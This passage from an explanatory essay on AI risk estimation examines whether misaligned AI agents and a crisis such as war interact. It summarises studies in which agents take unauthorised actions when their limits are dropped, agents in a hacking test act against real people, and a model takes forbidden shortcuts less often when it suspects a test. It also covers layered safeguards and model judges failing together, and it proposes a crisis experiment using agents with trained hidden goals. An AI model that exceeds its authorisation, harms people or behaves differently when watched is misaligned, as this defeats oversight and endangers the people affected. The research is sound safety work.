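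Published interactions can differ from the contrast r11 − r10 − r01 + r00 by a factor of two, depending on the definition used. According to *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026), the statistician Frank Yates defined the interaction as half the difference between A's effect with B present and its effect with B absent, so doubling his figure gives the contrast.

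A factorial experiment cannot measure the overlap π, because the experimenter chooses how often the factors coincide. With four equal cells, they coincide in a quarter of the runs. Estimating the total risk outside the laboratory therefore requires a value of π from another source.

### Missing limits and unsafe opportunities

In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a factorial experiment on AI agents at Tencent's Zhuque Lab. The agents did routine office and computing tasks in a simulated environment, and the experiment varied three factors. In half the runs, the software that condenses an agent's history left out the limits on what the agent was allowed to do. In half the runs, the environment made an unauthorised action possible, although the agent could always finish the task in a permitted way. The third factor was pressure to finish.

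Each of five models did six kinds of task five times in each of the eight combinations, for 1,200 runs in total. Ying and colleagues counted a run as a loss of control only if an unauthorised action changed something in the simulated environment. The table combines the runs with and without pressure.

| Limits | Unauthorised action | Runs | Runs with an unauthorised effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Impossible | 300 | 0% |
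| Missing | Impossible | 300 | 0% |
| Intact | Possible | 300 | 9.33% |
| Missing | Possible | 300 | 55% |

The contrast is 55 − 9.33 − 0 + 0, or 45.67 percentage points. If the runs were independent, its 95 percent range would be about 39 to 52 points.

The design forced the first two rows to be zero, because no agent can do what the environment makes impossible. The contrast is therefore just the effect of removing the limits once an opportunity exists. (In the terms of Bouke's audit, the boundary yield goes from 0 to 1.) Any two conditions that are both necessary for a harm will give a positive contrast, so only the size of the contrast is a finding.

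The published rates also allow a comparison whose result the design did not determine in advance. The rates below cover the 600 runs in which an unauthorised action was possible.

| | Normal pressure | High pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Limits intact | 8.7% | 10.0% |
| Limits missing | 49.3% | 60.7% |

Pressure added 1.3 points when the limits were intact and 11.3 when they were missing, a contrast of 10 points. With 150 runs in each cell, the 95 percent range for that contrast is about −3 to 23, which includes zero. Pressure raised the rate for four of the five models and lowered it slightly for the other.

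Two follow-ups used ten new kinds of task, always with high pressure and an unauthorised action available. With the limits missing, 62 percent of 250 runs had an unauthorised effect. When Ying and colleagues restored the limits and changed nothing else, none of 250 runs did. This is good evidence that the missing limits caused the harm. In a further test on four of the ten tasks, condensing the history was harmless as long as the condensed version kept the limits.

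The follow-ups also show how much the numbers depend on the tasks. When limits were intact, pressure was high and agents had an opportunity, they went out of bounds in 10 percent of runs in the first six kinds of task and in none in the next ten. When limits were missing, the rate ranged from 20 to 100 percent across tasks and from 30 to 92 percent across models. The contrast is an average over this variation, so a different set of tasks would have given a different average.

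An agent that has lost its instructions is more misinformed than misaligned, so the experiment is a better model of a safeguard breaking than of hazard A.

### Do safeguards fail together?

Developers usually plan to put several safeguards around an agent, so that one catches what another misses. How well this works depends on whether the safeguards fail on the same cases. This question concerns dependence, but it bears on r11 because one way to justify a cap on r11 is to count the barriers that would survive a war.

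In the classic experiment, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986), students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program that decided from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests before all 27 ran on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and even the worst was right on 99 percent of inputs. But two or more versions failed on the same input 1,255 times, compared with about 126 times expected if the versions had failed independently at the same rates.

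Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. More than one student overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first version failed every time the second did.

Supporters of the multi-version method criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson replied that these critics had misdescribed it. They had originally concluded only that independence failed for this program, and had allowed that other programs might differ and that voting among versions might still help.

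Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Of the resulting versions, 48 passed the first tests. On 429 of a million inputs, at least two of these versions failed together, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Many versions had confused two ways of drawing a circle around three points.

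Majority voting among three versions cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single version to 131. Most of that gain came from outvoting one bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average version would have failed about 173 times. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, because voting cannot correct a mistake that most of the versions share.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 percent of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from the same model, the share was 24 percent. Failures were also more strongly correlated on unusual inputs, such as the largest values allowed.

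Developers also use language models to judge the output of other models, so researchers have measured how often the judges make the same mistakes. If k models have errors with an average correlation of ρ, a standard formula gives the number of independent models that would supply as much information:

**k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).**

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to judges from seven developers. The judges decided how pairs of sentences were logically related. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) covers ten judges whose weights are public. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) covers forecasts by copies of a single model, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by three different models. The correlation in the second row and the effective number in the last row come from applying the formula to the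 published figures.

| Models | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Nine judges from seven developers | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Ten judges with public weights | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Ten copies of one model | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| Three forecasting models | 0.77 | 1.2 |

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports that human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. If judges' errors correlate at 0.39, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent ones.

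For safeguards, how often every layer fails together matters more. All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Since a single judge was wrong about a third of the time, the nine gave roughly as much protection as two or three independent judges would. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the 51 items may have been ambiguous.

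Better models may not solve the problem of shared errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. On one set of questions, the two chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third by chance. When both models were wrong, more accurate models chose the same wrong answer more often, even if they came from different companies.

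### Shared habits or hard questions?

These correlations depend on how the researcher defines independence. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the multiple-choice data, allowing for each question's difficulty. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative. But they estimated difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it look hard, and the shared errors are wrongly attributed to difficulty.

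When Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about an item, difficulty explained only 7 to 14 percent of the panel's shortfall on one dataset. The result therefore depends heavily on how difficulty is measured. Jo and colleagues prove that a flexible enough baseline can make any pattern of agreement look independent, so this is another identification problem.

Someone relying on the safeguards may not care why they fail together. As Knight and Leveson pointed out, what matters in operation is whether programs fail on the same input. But the cause matters when conditions change. Suppose two safeguards each miss 1 percent of easy attacks and 50 percent of hard ones, and their misses are independent among attacks of the same difficulty.

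| Share of attacks that are hard | Each safeguard misses | Both miss | Both miss if independent overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.04% |
| 20% | 10.8% | 5.0% | 1.2% |

A war that made hard attacks ten times as common would make a joint failure about ten times as likely, even if it damaged neither safeguard. Peacetime tests on a typical mix of attacks would not reveal this increase.

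Real defences may work in a similar way. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier test of seven safeguards against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to bypass a model's safety training. In all fifteen pairs the testers could measure, the two safeguards tended to fail together. Nearly all of these associations disappeared among attacks of similar difficulty.

Multiplying the separate failure rates of layered safeguards can underestimate how often they fail together, because even a small shared weakness can account for most joint failures, as in the beta-factor model. Developers can instead test the whole stack on the same cases, including many hard ones, and choose layers that work in different ways. Adding a second language model to check the first may help little. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) warns that such checkers often fail for the same reasons as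 the systems they check.

### From the sandbox to the world

Making a test more realistic can make it dangerous. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents internet access in a hacking test to match the tools a real attacker would have, and in a few runs the agents took sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, then tightened internet access and added live monitoring before resuming most of its work. *The Missing Boundary* simulated every effect, which is safer, but no person could notice the damage and step in, as someone might in a real company.

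The contrast also depends on the levels the experimenter chooses for "on" and "off". A crisis in the laboratory might mean a short deadline, which is much less severe than a war. Even the sign of an effect can depend on the setting. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) reports that a safety intervention had opposite effects in Japanese and English in simulated groups of agents.

A low rate of harm may also mean that the agents could not do harm. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) describes tests of agents that operate phones. When the agents did not receive an image of the screen, their rate of unsafe actions fell from 13 to 4 percent, but the share of runs that were neither safe nor unsafe rose from 35 to 77 percent. If agents are too weak to do harm in any cell, the contrast will be close to zero, and that result will not apply to stronger agents.

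A further problem is that models may behave differently when they suspect a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured how often Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took forbidden shortcuts in one environment. Adding a line that said the environment was measuring the model's behaviour cut the rate from 34 to 7 percent. The same line cut the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 percent. peralice considers these results tentative.

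A model's suspicion that it is being tested can badly distort the contrast if it is stronger in one cell than in the others. Suppose the true rates of harm are 1 percent with neither factor, 5 percent with either one alone and 30 percent with both, so the contrast is 21 points. If the combination looks contrived, a model may suspect a test only when both factors are present. A fall of four-fifths, like Fable 5.2's, would then reduce the 30 percent to 6 and the contrast to −3 points.

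Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real situations. All six made safe decisions less often in the tests, so researchers can't assume that tests make models look safer than they are. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results a lot. The line that peralice added revealed some of the test's purpose, which may be why it worked.

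The largest gap in sandbox experiments is that they contain no governments, armies or companies. In the running example, r11 depends on what these institutions would do about misaligned agents during a major war, and researchers can't randomly assign wars to countries.

### What a measured contrast can refute

Despite these gaps, experiments can challenge the practice of adding separate risks without an interaction term, which assumes that π or the contrast is zero. Ying and colleagues show that the contrast can be far from zero when one condition removes a restraint and the other provides an opening. War might provide such an opening for misaligned agents by disabling the people or systems that monitor them. Anyone who sets the contrast to zero should have to explain why war would not have this effect, or why something else, such as the destruction of data centres, would offset it.

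This argument supports a positive contrast but doesn't give its size. The ratio measured in the experiment varies too much between two sets of office tasks to be relied on for the war in the running example. In the factorial part, the rate with both conditions was 5.9 times the sum of the separate rates. Applied to the running example, where r10 + r01 = 0.03, that ratio would make r11 about 0.18. But in the ten follow-up tasks, the separate rates were zero, so the same calculation gives no finite ratio.

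Butler and Finelli's warning that experiments cannot confirm independence at very low failure rates also applies here. A contrast near zero in a few thousand runs would not rule out an interaction in the rare, severe conditions that matter for a catastrophe.

### A more informative experiment

An experiment closer to the running example would give hazard A and hazard B recognisable counterparts:

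- **Factor A:** the agents have a hidden goal that researchers trained into them, or are otherwise identical agents without it.
- **Factor B:** the overseers work in normal conditions or in a simulated crisis, with less time, unreliable communications and competing emergencies.
- **Outcome:** the agents cause unauthorised damage inside the simulation, and the overseers fail to contain it before a deadline.

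The researchers would record blocked attempts as well as successful ones, so they could tell whether a crisis made the agents try more often or made the overseers stop them less often. Running the crisis at several levels of severity would show whether the contrast grows steeply as severity increases. The researchers would also need to check whether the agents more often suspected they were being tested in some cells than in others.

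A rough formula gives the number of runs needed in each cell for an 80 percent chance of detecting the contrast at the usual 5 percent significance level:

**7.85 × [r00(1 − r00) + r10(1 − r10) + r01(1 − r01) + r11(1 − r11)] / contrast².**

The table uses the running example's values, r00 = 0, r10 = 0.02 and r01 = 0.01, but here they are rates of simulated damage.

| r11 | Contrast | Runs per cell | Total runs |
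|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.17 | about 50 | about 200 |
| 0.10 | 0.07 | about 190 | about 770 |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | about 1,500 | about 6,000 |
| 0.04 | 0.01 | about 5,300 | about 21,000 |

Repeating the same few scenarios would not be enough. If each cell had its own scenarios, with ten runs of each and a correlation of 0.2 between results within a scenario, the experiment would need 2.8 times as many runs as it would if all runs were independent. Using every scenario in all four cells would remove the part of this increase caused by some scenarios being more dangerous in every cell. The contrast could still differ between scenarios, so the researchers would need a wide range of them.

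Thousands of runs are feasible if software plays the overseers. With human teams, 200 exercises might be realistic, and they would reliably detect only a large contrast. A sensible compromise would be to run most of the experiment with simulated overseers and repeat part of it with officials and security staff, to see whether both respond to a crisis in the same way.

The results could test the assumption that a war would disable at most one of three barriers, which is the basis for capping r11 at 0.2. An exercise could measure how often a crisis disables both monitoring and isolation. It could not measure this for a barrier such as cooperation between governments, so that part of the cap would still rest on judgement.
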